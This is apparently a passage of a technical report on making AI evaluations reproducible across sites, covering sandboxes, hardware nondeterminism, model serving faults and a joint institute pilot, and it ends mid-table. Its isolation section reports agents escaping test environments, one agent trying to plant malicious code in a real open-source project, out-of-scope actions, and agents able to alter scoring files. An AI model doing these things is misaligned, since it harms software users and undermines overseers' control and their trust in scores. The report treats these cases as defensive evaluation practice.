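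Terminal-Bench also changed its version numbering to show what a second site has to redo. If the first number changes, the evaluator must run the agents again, because the tasks, prompts or resources are different. If the second changes, rescoring the old runs is enough, and if the third changes, the old scores remain valid. This is more useful for reruns than the Network's scheme, in which new questions change only the second number. The third-number rule deserves some caution because it covers fixing a package at one version when it had been changing, and Poolside's repairs suggest that such changes can decide whether a task works at all.

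### One format for many agent benchmarks

Terminal-Bench runs on Harbor, a framework that its team introduced with version 2.0 in November 2025. A Harbor task is a directory with an instruction for the agent, an environment, tests and a reference solution. A settings file called `task.toml` contains lines such as these:

```toml
[agent]
timeout_sec = 28800

[environment]
docker_image = "ORGANISATION/IMAGE@sha256:DIGEST"
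cpus = 2
memory_mb = 4096
storage_mb = 10240
allow_internet = false
```

The file gives a single figure for memory rather than a separate reservation and limit. Harbor's *Managing Resources* explains that a separate enforcement policy determines how Harbor applies the memory and processor core figures with each sandbox provider. Two sites can therefore enforce the same file differently. Other software may also ignore some of the settings. Evaluators can run Harbor tasks inside Inspect, but Meridian Labs' *Task Format* notes that the agent's time limit then has no effect. Someone who ran Terminal-Bench 4.0 this way would have to set the eight-hour limit separately.

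Harbor can also run benchmarks that other teams wrote in other formats, using programs called adapters to translate them into its own. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes adapters for more than 80 benchmarks. Without a common format, a team that wants to run 80 benchmarks with 22 agents may have to write 1,760 connections, one for each pair. With Harbor, it needs 80 adapters and 22 agent connections.

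Translating a test can change it, so the team runs automated checks on each adapter, then has trained reviewers examine it, and requires the reference solutions to pass the adapted tests. Some reference solutions fail for reasons unrelated to the adapter. In SWE-bench Pro, 15 of the published solutions were invalid and nine more ran out of time. Changing sandbox providers can also affect results. All 200 reference solutions for FeatureBench passed in Docker, but two failed on the cloud service Modal, one because a download timed out and the other because a program crashed.

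The most direct check is a parity experiment. The team runs the same agent and model, with the same prompts and settings, on the original benchmark and the adapted one, by default three times each. The adapter passes if the two average scores agree within a margin based on their standard errors. This catches large mistakes but can miss moderate ones. Suppose each average has a standard error of 2 points and the team accepts gaps of up to twice the standard error of the difference, or about 5.7 points (2 × √(2² + 2²)). An adapter that shifted the true score by 4 points would still pass about seven times in ten. Some experiments also cover very few tasks. The team used only ten of the 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, a security benchmark.

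The meaning of a pass also depends on the benchmark. Some original benchmarks have no agent, only questions for a model to answer directly. For these, the team adds an agent to a copy of the original and compares the adapter with that copy. A pass then shows that the two agent versions agree, but not that either would give the published score.

Later reviews found faults in adapters whose reference solutions had all passed. In four tasks from GAIA2, a benchmark of simulated apps, the scorer waits for an event that never happens, so every agent runs out of time. On MMAU, a test of audio understanding, agents receive a transcript instead of the audio, although some questions are about the speaker's emotion. Reading some of the failed runs would reveal either fault.

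### Crashes, retries and what the agent knows

Crashes, like failed network requests, need to be handled the same way at both sites. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks and crashes on six others. It scores 50% if crashes count as failures, but 53% (50 out of 94) if the evaluator excludes them.

Shi and colleagues repeat a run if the infrastructure caused the failure, such as a provider outage, but not if the agent ran out of time. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how much agents can speed up programs, similarly excludes runs that an outside service interrupted but counts those in which the agent ran out of memory. These rules are sensible, but a run that exceeds a strict resource limit for one second is hard to classify, because both the agent's choice of tool and the evaluator's choice of limit contribute. The evaluator should decide such cases before seeing the scores and publish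 how many there were.

An agent can also plan around its limits if it knows them. Harbor-Index, a selection of 82 hard tasks from the adapted benchmarks, states the time limit and available memory in each instruction, so an evaluator who changes the limits must change the instruction too. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents manage changing workloads, the prompt mentions 8 GB of memory, but the sandbox didn't enforce that limit. A second site that enforced it would be running a harder test.

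### Rebuilding images for Arm processors

Most servers have Intel or AMD processors, which use an instruction set called x86-64. Arm processors use a different one. An image contains many compiled programs, and programs compiled for one instruction set don't run directly on processors that use the other.

This affects evaluators who want to use Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer in Bristol with Arm processors. According to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*, the original Isambard was among the first production supercomputers built around Arm. Researchers, government bodies and small companies can apply for time on the current machine, so it suits a British rerun that needs a lot of computing power.

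To move a task to an Arm machine, an evaluator has to rebuild its image from the Dockerfile, starting from an Arm version of the operating system. The evaluator also has to compile packages that exist only for x86-64 from source or replace them with other versions. The evaluator can then publish both images under one name, and container software will pick the one that fits the machine. Because that name refers to two different sets of files, the log should include the digest of the image that ran. Shared supercomputers often don't allow Docker, so the evaluator may also need to convert the image for other software such as Apptainer.

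Emulation avoids the rebuild by translating x86-64 instructions while the program runs. But it is slow, so agents may run out of time on tasks they would otherwise finish, and speed measurements become meaningless. Some tasks can't be moved to Arm at all. If the agent has to exploit a flaw in a compiled x86-64 program, an Arm version of that program is a different challenge.

After a rebuild, the evaluator should run the reference solutions on both kinds of machine, then run the same agent on both for a sample of tasks. It's often easier to keep the sandboxes on x86-64 servers and run only the model on the supercomputer, if the site's network rules allow the two to communicate. The sandboxes then need no changes, although graphics chips can introduce small numerical differences in the model's answers.

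### Isolation has to move with the test

In 2026, some agents left their test environments during evaluations. Anyone who receives a portable agent test therefore has to reproduce its isolation as well as its tasks. Much of that isolation comes from the host's network rules, the container's privileges and the monitoring, which are not part of the container image.

Agents can also do harm without leaving the sandbox. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a cyber challenge in which UK AISI gave agents internet access. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. UK AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope across ten of them. It has since begun to restrict internet access in its cyber tests and to add monitoring that can stop an agent during a run.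 A second site would not get either safeguard by copying only the image.

A list of passed security tests is limited evidence that a sandbox is safe. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) reports on seven successive versions of a container system for coding agents. The first version withstood all 52 of its scripted attacks, yet testers found four serious weaknesses in it. They found nine across all versions, and each involved something the host machine shared with the container. A receiving site has a different host and shares different things with the container, so it should run its own security tests.

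Isolation also protects the score. If the agent and the scorer share a container, the agent may be able to alter the files the scorer depends on, as Shi and colleagues found when they reviewed adapters. Cutting off the network stops the agent from looking up published answers but breaks tasks that need to download packages, so the test should include local copies of those packages.

Tightening the sandbox can accidentally change results, as Poolside's kernel problem shows, so the evaluator should then recheck the scoring with answers known to pass or fail. Nguyen did this on 481 tasks. The reference solution passed and an empty answer failed on every task, and the verdicts matched those of the previous version.

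### Settings to publish

*Accelerate Bench* is a good model for part of this record. It gives the exact Intel processor, the cores and memory for its tasks, the eight-hour limit and the rule for excluding runs. For an agent test that others can repeat, the evaluator should publish:

- the digest of every image, and the processor type for which it was built
- the memory reservation and the memory limit for each task, and what happens when an agent exceeds the limit
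- the number of processor cores, the disk space and the maximum number of processes
- the time limits for the agent and the scorer, and whether time spent waiting for the model counts
- the host's processor model, kernel and sandbox software, and how many sandboxes ran on it at once
- which outside addresses the agent and the scorer could reach, and where the second site can get copies of the packages
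- what the prompt said about time and resources
- the rule for crashes, with the number of runs that the evaluator counted as failures, repeated or excluded
- the reference solutions that failed on this machine
- the container's privileges, what it shared with the host, and who could stop a run

The evaluator may prefer to send the details of the last item to the receiving institute privately, because a public description of a sandbox could help a later agent escape it.

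## Serving the same model on different hardware

Two institutes can run identical sandboxes and still get different answers from the same model, because the model runs outside the sandbox, on separate chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), with its own inference software. Some of the differences come from rounding, which changes the wording of most long answers but usually moves the score on a benchmark with hundreds of questions by only a point or so. Mistakes in the set-up can change the score much more, and an evaluator who can't distinguish them from rounding may blame the chips for a fault in the prompt.

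### From a rounding error to a different answer

A model's weights are numbers, and the model answers a prompt through a long series of multiplications and additions. Chips store the numbers with limited precision. BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run language models, keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers.

In BF16, the result of 256 + 1 + 1 can depend on the order of addition. A chip that adds from left to right first gets 257, which BF16 can't represent. Because 257 is halfway between 256 and 258, the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. Adding the last 1 gives 257 again, which is rounded to 256 in the same way. A chip that adds 1 + 1 first gets 2, and then 256 + 2 gives the correct answer, 258.

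GPUs usually keep running totals in FP32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits, and round to BF16 when they store the result. FP32 gives 258 in either order. But long sums of fractions are rounded in FP32 too, so the order of addition can still change the total very slightly. If the total is very close to the point where rounding switches from one BF16 number to the next, that difference can change which number the chip stores.

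Each number a model layer produces is typically a sum of thousands of products. A GPU splits the sum into parts, computes them simultaneously and combines the partial totals. The order of addition therefore depends on how the GPU splits the sum, which varies with the batch size, the number of chips and the type of chip.

A server processes several requests together in a batch. The batch size changes the shape of the matrices, which may lead the software to choose a different routine or split the sums differently. The answer to one request can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines Lab argued in September 2025 that this is the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying answers to the same prompt. Simon Willison notes on his blog that the argument also applies to models running on ordinary processors and on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

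Operators often spread a large model over several chips. If they divide each layer's matrices between the chips (tensor parallelism), every chip computes part of each sum, so the partial totals depend on the number of chips. If they give each chip complete layers instead, the number of chips doesn't affect the sums. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports identical results from one, two and four chips using this second method.

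Different generations of Nvidia chips have different circuits for multiplying matrices, which add numbers in different orders and round differently. Nvidia's software also uses different routines for each generation. Switching between two chips of the same model is not a problem. Cankaya compared A100 chips at two cloud companies and found no differences.

At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable one (greedy decoding), so a rounding difference matters only if it changes which token is most probable. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show a case in which one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The two runs then continue from different text, and in a long piece of reasoning they may use different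 methods and reach different results.

Such close calls are rare at any single token but common over a whole answer. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap between the logarithms of the top two probabilities. The gap was below 0.1 at about 1% of positions. If two tokens shared all the probability, that would mean a split of 52.5% to 47.5% or closer. Changing the type of chip shifted the gap by a median of 0.063 in BF16. These values imply that the chance p of a given token flipping is very roughly 0.3%. The chance of at least one flip in L tokens is 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ, which is about 45% for an answer of 200 tokens and 95% for one of 1,000.

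Higher precision makes flips rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Cooper and colleagues found that the number of flips is roughly proportional to the size of the rounding differences.

### How far the scores move

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark scores in a study later retitled *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They ran four models with seven or eight billion parameters in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of Nvidia chip (L40S and A100), two or four chips, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. These runs all used greedy decoding, with the same weights, prompts and inference program for each model. The table shows the standard deviation of each model's score across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, for two of the five benchmarks, AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition with 30 questions) and MATH500 (a set of 500 mathematics problems).

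| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The paper's headline standard deviation of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three questions on AIME, where each question is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500 the same model's score varied by about one point, even though more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere in the text. Most changes of wording don't change the final answer, and those that do can either correct it or make it wrong. Answer length varied far more. On AIME its standard deviation was about 9,200 tokens for this model and 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which matters to anyone who measures how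 many tokens reasoning uses or sets a token budget.

Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several answers at a temperature above zero and reporting the average with error bars. They recommend FP32 for evaluators who can do only one greedy run. In their data, increasing the number of answers per AIME question from 16 to 64 reduced the variation in the first model's average across set-ups from 1.7 points to 0.4. The spreads were similar with FP32 (1.2 and 0.7), so ordinary sampling randomness probably caused much of this variation.

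FP32 takes twice as much memory and time as BF16. The team proposes a remedy called LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before using them. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged with it.

Cooper and colleagues tested LayerCast on three chips (A100, L40S and H100), with three models and four benchmarks. In plain BF16, the models' text differed between at least two of the chips on 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the test. With LayerCast, the highest figure was 0.51%. Some differences remain because Nvidia's software still adds numbers in a different order on each chip, and LayerCast only makes the rounding errors smaller.

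Their own system, ReproFuse, fixes the order of addition based only on the shape of the matrices, and uses only basic instructions whose rounding an international standard specifies exactly. The matrix multiplications then matched to the last bit on all three chips. Across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, one arithmetic problem still produced different text, though the final answer was the same. The text differed because ReproFuse doesn't cover the attention routine, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. ReproFuse also ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

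In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) looked at the token probabilities instead of the text. They ran four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on three Nvidia chips and on Huawei's Ascend 910. The models answered ten exam questions 50 times in each set-up, in batches of 2 to 16 that also contained other, randomly chosen questions. The team recorded how much each token's probability varied, up to the point where the runs diverged.

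Most probabilities hardly changed. The variation was largest for tokens with probabilities between about 20% and 80%, and very small near 0% and 100%. This follows from how models turn scores into probabilities. With two candidate tokens, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the difference between their scores, and a small change in d changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much. If d changes by 0.06, a probability of 50% moves by 1.5 points, but one of 99% moves by only 0.06 points. Fu and colleagues suggest that an evaluator may therefore be able to estimate a model's sensitivity from one run, by counting the tokens with mid-range probabilities.

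The amount of variation was almost the same on all four chips. But the team compared each chip only with itself, so the result doesn't show that an Ascend chip gives the same answers as an A100. Fu and colleagues also found more variation in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones. The experiments differed, as the first changed the other questions in the batch and the second changed the hardware. Evaluators shouldn't assume that either a small or a large batch is safer.

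### Repeatability on one set-up

Reproducing a model's output on one set-up is much easier than reproducing it across two kinds of chip. *BlockLock* (2026), a proposal for reproducible inference, promises identical results only within one deployment and treats each type of GPU as a separate deployment.

Cankaya found that ordinary inference software is already repeatable if nothing relevant changes. The exceptions were certain routines for models with weights in compressed integer formats, which add partial totals in whatever order they happen to finish. For everything else, an evaluator who wants to repeat a run exactly has to record five things:

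- the exact model of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format used
- how the operator divided the model between chips
- the versions of all the software, including any custom routines
- the batch size at every step

Changing the version of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, can substantially change a model's internal values. They differed by 1–5% between versions 11.8 and 12.1, but moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on an A100.

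Batch size is the hardest item to control. An institute with its own machine can send the same requests in the same batches, but on a shared server the load changes constantly, so the batches do too. Batch-invariant computation removes the problem by adding up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the inference program SGLang does this for long prompts. Normally SGLang fills each chunk with up to 8,192 tokens and cuts a prompt wherever the chunk is full, so the cut depends on the other prompts. In the batch-invariant mode it cuts only at multiples of 2,048 tokens. A prompt of 6,000 tokens is therefore always split into pieces of 2,048, 2,048 and 1,904.

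LMSYS tested the batch-invariant mode with 50 trials in changing batches. In the worst case the normal mode gave 18 different outputs where there should have been one, while the batch-invariant mode gave one output in every test. The batch-invariant mode was 34% slower on average with the two faster attention programs.

Estimates of the slowdown from Thinking Machines Lab's original routines differ, with LMSYS giving 61.5% and Cankaya about 20%. The lower figure probably covers only matrix multiplication, which is how Cooper and colleagues describe it. A system called LLM-42 avoids some of the slowdown by generating text at full speed, checking it against a repeatable computation and going back if the two disagree. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), only the requests that need repeatable answers then slow the server down.

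The Chinese company DeepSeek built batch-invariant routines into the inference code for DeepSeek-V4, which it released in April 2026. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek reports little overhead overall and negligible overhead during text generation. The usual way to speed up attention is to split one long text across many parts of the chip, which changes the order of addition. jianyuh (2026) describes in *DeepSeek V4 Infra* how DeepSeek uses two attention routines to avoid this, and notes that DeepSeek's compiler turns off fast but imprecise arithmetic by default. If the overhead is as low for other models, it is no longer a good reason for a hosting company to refuse evaluators a repeatable mode.

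Batch invariance doesn't guarantee the same results when the number of chips changes. SGLang's mode gave the same results on one chip and on two, but LMSYS says that using more than two needs further changes. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* calls consistency across different numbers of chips an open problem that batch-invariant routines don't solve.

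A second site that lacks the original type of chip can also imitate it in software. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces every rounding step of four Nvidia chips. Its results exactly matched those of the real chips on the main building blocks of a small model, Qwen3-4B. The program is far too slow to run a whole benchmark, but an evaluator could use it to check a sample of disputed outputs.

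Repeatability is most useful for finding faults, because any change in the output of a repeatable run has a cause that the evaluator can look for. It doesn't make a score more accurate. If rounding makes a model get two AIME questions wrong on one set-up, a perfectly repeatable run will get the same two wrong every time. To estimate a model's ability, the evaluator should spend money on more answers per question rather than on repeatability.

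### Moving to TPU, AMD or Huawei chips

A few years ago, much of the software wouldn't run on another company's chips. Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) tested the main machine learning libraries, such as PyTorch, on GPUs and TPUs in *The Grand Illusion*. A library could lose more than 40% of its key functions when moved from one type of chip to the other, and some that still worked were too slow to be useful.

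Support for large language models has improved a lot since then. SGLang's batch-invariant mode can run on AMD chips. DeepInfer, the inference framework behind DeepSeek's own services, supports both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). DeepSeek has also released the code it uses to serve DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). An institute with Ascend chips can therefore start from the developer's own code for that model, which removes many chances for error.

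Inference software can still have problems with new models at first. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip industry, found that DeepSeek-V4 ran badly on AMD's software in the days after its release, and that AMD's engineers greatly improved its performance within a month. SemiAnalysis also had to repair part of the code of TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's inference program. An evaluator who has to test a new model in its first week should use the inference program and chips that the developer recommends, and move to other hardware later.

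Most of this evidence covers whether and how fast models run, not whether they score the same. Cooper and colleagues describe exact agreement between different makers' chips as an open problem. Their method should in principle work on any chip that follows the arithmetic standard, but the makers' software also differs. For now, an institute that moves a test from Nvidia to Huawei chips can only show that the scores agree within a tolerance.

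Before paying for a full benchmark, the institute can measure the numerical differences by feeding both set-ups the same finished text and comparing the probabilities they assign to each token, as Cankaya did. If each set-up generated its own answer, the comparison would have to stop at the first token that differed, because the preceding text would no longer match. Rounding produces differences of a few percentage points on uncertain tokens. If a token's probability falls from 95% on the old set-up to 5% on the new one, something besides rounding has gone wrong.

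Changing one thing at a time also helps. Cankaya ranked the sources of numerical difference by size. The number format had the largest effect, followed by the attention software and then the type of chip, with batch size and the number of chips near the bottom. The ranking comes from Nvidia chips and doesn't measure benchmark scores, but it suggests that the number format and attention software that come with new chips matter more than the chips themselves. If possible, an institute should switch to the new format and software on its old chips before moving to the new ones.

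### Larger faults

The number format used to store a model's parameters has a large effect on results because compression discards information. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 35 GB at 4 bits, but 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values. Some developers release their models in a compressed format and report scores for it, so a rerun needs the format that produced the developer's score. Short tests can miss the damage from compressing a model further. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, looks for it with a mathematics benchmark that has very long answers.

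Faults in the chat template can be worse. Soon after Moonshot released a version of its open-weight model Kimi K2, an engineer ran the company's test of tool calls on the inference program vLLM. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* tells what happened. On Moonshot's own servers, 4,000 requests had led to 1,286 valid tool calls. On vLLM they led to 218, for three reasons:

- The prompt lacked the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text and often made no tool call. For security reasons vLLM passed on only those options that the template explicitly declared, and the template hadn't declared this one.
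- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template then printed the list's program code into the prompt.
- vLLM discarded some correct tool calls because their identifiers had a slightly unusual format.

The missing marker didn't cause an error message. The engineer found it by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending the finished text to the model, which made most of the failures disappear. After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007.

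Another 318 calls were still invalid, and many were for tools not listed in the request. Moonshot's servers prevent this with a component that restricts the model's output to the permitted tools. That component isn't part of the weights, so someone who downloads the model and serves it perfectly will still get a lower score than the official service. Before calling such a gap a failed rerun, an evaluator should ask the developer what other software was running when it measured its score.

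A template can also make output differ between two chips when the chips aren't the cause. Llama 3.2's template inserts the current date into the prompt. Cooper and colleagues ran their tests over two days, and the change of date alone made the output differ between chips on up to 37.6% of the problems. They then set the date to a fixed value.

A server that accepts less text than the developer's did may reject long prompts or cut off part of them, and an agent can lose its original instructions halfway through a task. A limit on answer length is just as harmful for reasoning models. Moonshot allows 98,304 tokens per answer on the AIME 2025 mathematics benchmark. A host that stopped at 32,768 would cut off every longer answer before the result, and the scorer would mark it wrong. The log usually shows why each answer ended, so the evaluator can count those that hit the limit.

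Some faults come from wrong settings. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that when users complained about low benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, the company traced a significant share of the cases to the sampling settings. Moonshot's service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 when the model is reasoning. An evaluator who sets the temperature to zero to make a run more repeatable may therefore be testing the model under conditions its developer did not intend.

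### Differences between hosting companies

Many companies rent out access to the same open-weight models, and each chooses all of these settings for itself. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares these hosts with Moonshot's own service on 4,000 requests, using two measures. The first is whether the model calls a tool on the same requests as it does on Moonshot's servers. The score for this is the harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), of precision (P), the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and recall (R), the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the host also made. The second measure is the share of tool calls that have the required format.

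Moonshot's service scores below 100% on the first measure even when compared with itself, because the model's answers are partly random. Repeated runs of the K2 0905 version averaged 84%, with a low of 82.71%, and Moonshot set the pass mark at 80%. The table gives some results from November 2025.

| Service running K2 0905 | Agreement on when to call a tool | Tool calls | Calls in the right format |
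|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 84% on average | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| Together | At least 80% | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

Chance can't explain the difference between 72% and 100% over more than a thousand calls. Six of the 14 outside set-ups, including vLLM and SGLang, scored between 72% and 76% on format and passed on timing. Since vLLM's remaining errors came largely from calls to tools that weren't on offer, the others probably also lacked Moonshot's restriction on output, and they may have run the model itself correctly. All of Groq's calls had the right format, so an evaluator who checked only format would have missed that Groq often made them on different requests from Moonshot.

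A company's name is a poor guide to how well it will serve a given model. All of DeepInfra's tool calls were in the right format with K2 0905, but 86.9% were with Kimi K2 Thinking. Chutes made 3,657 tool calls with Kimi K2 Thinking, compared with 1,958 on Moonshot's service.

Moonshot sells access to its models, so it competes with the companies it ranks, and it measures them against its own service. But it has published half of the requests, so others can check the results, and the evaluation framework EvalScope includes the test as a ready-made benchmark, *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* also cites a test by Andon Labs that found better tool calls on the official service. The figures are a year old, and hosts may have fixed their faults since, so an evaluator should test the host again instead of relying on the table.

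An evaluator rerunning a test through a hosting company should choose one host, set the software never to switch to another, and record the host's name. Otherwise, a service that passes requests on to many hosts may mix several versions of the model in a single score.

### An acceptance test

Before running an evaluation, an institute should check that it is serving the model correctly. Moonshot's newer Kimi Vendor Verifier is a good starting point. It first checks that the service enforces the right settings, then tests image input, long answers, tool calls and agentic coding. Moonshot publishes reference scores, such as 98.4% on AIME 2025 averaged over 32 attempts, along with the temperature and length limits used to get them. The whole sequence takes about 15 hours on 16 Nvidia H20 chips. The agentic coding test isn't public because it depends on Moonshot's sandboxes.

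For a model without such a kit, an institute can build its own test in this order, which puts the cheap checks first:

1. Write down the set-up. This means Cankaya's five items, plus the sampling settings, the length limits and the chat template. For a hosted model, ask the host for whatever it will disclose.
2. Compare the finished prompts. Take about ten conversations, including one with an empty message and one with earlier tool calls, and check that the exact tokens sent to the model match those from the developer's reference code. Set any date to a fixed value.
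3. Test the length limits. Put an instruction at the start of the longest prompt the evaluation will use and see whether the model follows it. Then set a task that needs a very long answer and check why the answer ended.
4. Test repeatability. Send 20 prompts at temperature zero, first alone and then in batches of different sizes, and count the different outputs. In a batch-invariant mode there should be one per prompt. In the normal mode several are acceptable, but they should differ because of close calls between tokens, and none should be empty or garbled.
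5. Compare token probabilities with a reference on the same fixed text, if the developer or another institute can supply one.
6. Test tool calls if the evaluation involves an agent. Check the format and the timing separately.
7. Run two benchmarks with published scores, one with short answers and one with long ones, using the developer's settings. Neither should be the benchmark whose score is in dispute.

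The institute has to set the pass marks before it sees the results, and they should reflect how much scores from a correct set-up vary. Suppose five runs on the developer's own service average 80% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. A run on a correct set-up will score more than two standard deviations from that average about one time in seven, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. With a band of three standard deviations, or 3.6 points, a run will fall outside about one time in twenty. If the developer published a single score and offers no access, the institute can estimate the spread from repeated runs on its own machine.

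The institute can also check that the test fails when it should by deliberately removing the marker that opens the model's turn, halving the limit on answers, or loading a more compressed version of the model. If the test still passes, it needs more questions or longer ones.

When a set-up fails, the institute should check the settings, the template and the length limits before suspecting the chips. After each repair it should run the whole test again and keep the failed attempts in the log. Before each later session and after every software update, a shorter version is enough, with the prompt comparison, a few tool calls and some fixed questions. With a hosted model, the institute should also repeat this shorter version during a long evaluation, because the host can change its software without notice. These checks catch honest mistakes, but a host that deliberately substitutes another model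 could recognise the test questions and use the right model only for those.

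## Running one test at several institutions and reconciling the scores

Two institutes can serve the same model correctly and still get different scores, because each has its own prompts, length limits and scoring code. In October and November 2024, government institutes from the US, UK and Singapore tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B as a pilot for the new International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They got different scores, traced the cause and published what they had learned.

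### The November 2024 pilot

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) wanted to practise joint testing, so it used old public benchmarks even though strong models already scored close to the maximum on them. Experts from the three institutes met weekly and wrote down the settings they chose. They used two frameworks, Moonshot and Inspect.

One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. All three institutes put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step. Even so, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8 ± 0.6% in the UK's and 96.4 ± 0.5% in the US's.

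To find out why, the institutes exchanged their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to the limit on answer length and to parsing, the step in which the code extracts the final answer from the model's text. A correct solution can be marked wrong if the limit cuts it off before the final number or if the parser doesn't accept the number's format.

After the repairs, Singapore's score was 96.2%. GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 questions, so if Singapore ran all of them, correct answers rose from about 1,186 to 1,269, a net gain of 83. Before the repairs, Singapore had marked about 133 answers wrong, more than 60% of them because of the test set-up.

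Nobody could have worked this out from the average score, because a badly served model or a weak prompt could also have produced 89.9%. In the logs, it is easy to recognise an answer that breaks off mid-sentence or a correct number marked wrong.

### Whether the last 1.6 points are real

The UK and US scores still differed by 1.6 points. The Network's report doesn't define the ± figures, but they match the usual standard error of a percentage, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For the UK this is √(0.948 × 0.052/1,319), or 0.61 points, and for the US it is 0.51 points. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.61² + 0.51²), or about 0.8 points. The 1.6-point gap is twice that, and chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about one time in twenty.

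The runs weren't independent, though, because both institutes used the same questions, and a question that is hard at one site is usually hard at the other. It is better to compare the runs question by question. If b is the number of questions the model answered correctly only in the US run, and c is the number it answered correctly only in the UK run, then the gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

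The UK run had about 69 wrong answers and the US run about 48, so b − c is 21 however the errors overlap. But the standard error depends on the overlap:

| Both runs wrong | Only the UK run wrong (b) | Only the US run wrong (c) | Standard error of the gap | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66 | 45 | 0.80 points | 2.0 |
| 40 | 29 | 8 | 0.46 points | 3.5 |
| 48 | 21 | 0 | 0.34 points | 4.6 |

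Coincidence alone would produce an overlap of about three failed questions, so assuming that overlap gives the same result as treating the runs as independent. The Network didn't publish the real overlap, but it was probably much larger, since the same model tends to fail on the same hard or faulty questions. The gap is therefore probably stronger evidence of a real difference than it appears from the published figures. One possible cause of the difference is the worked examples in the prompt. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, and their final scores were only 0.2 points apart.

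The institutes can also use the comparison to find specific disagreements to read. With an overlap of 40, there would be 37. If the set-ups were equivalent, those should split about evenly between the two sites, and a split of 29 to 8 would be very unlikely.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarises a February 2026 report, explains why the usual standard error formula can mislead. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The usual formula includes variation from the choice of questions, which matters for generalized accuracy but is shared by two sites that use the same questions. The resulting margin of error is therefore too wide for benchmark accuracy.

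The variation that remains comes from questions that the model gets right only some of the time, like the 40 uncertain challenges in the capture-the-flag example. If the model answers question i of n correctly with probability pᵢ, the standard deviation of its score between runs is √(Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/n. In NIST's example from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% both on questions about small tables and on questions about whether an argument was valid, but they answered each table question more consistently from run to run. Two sites should therefore expect their scores to agree more closely on the table questions.

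### Different prompts on purpose

The pilot also included SQuAD 2.0, in which the model reads a passage and is asked questions about it, some of which the passage doesn't answer. The institutes wrote different prompts for this test to see how much the wording mattered. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 |
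|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
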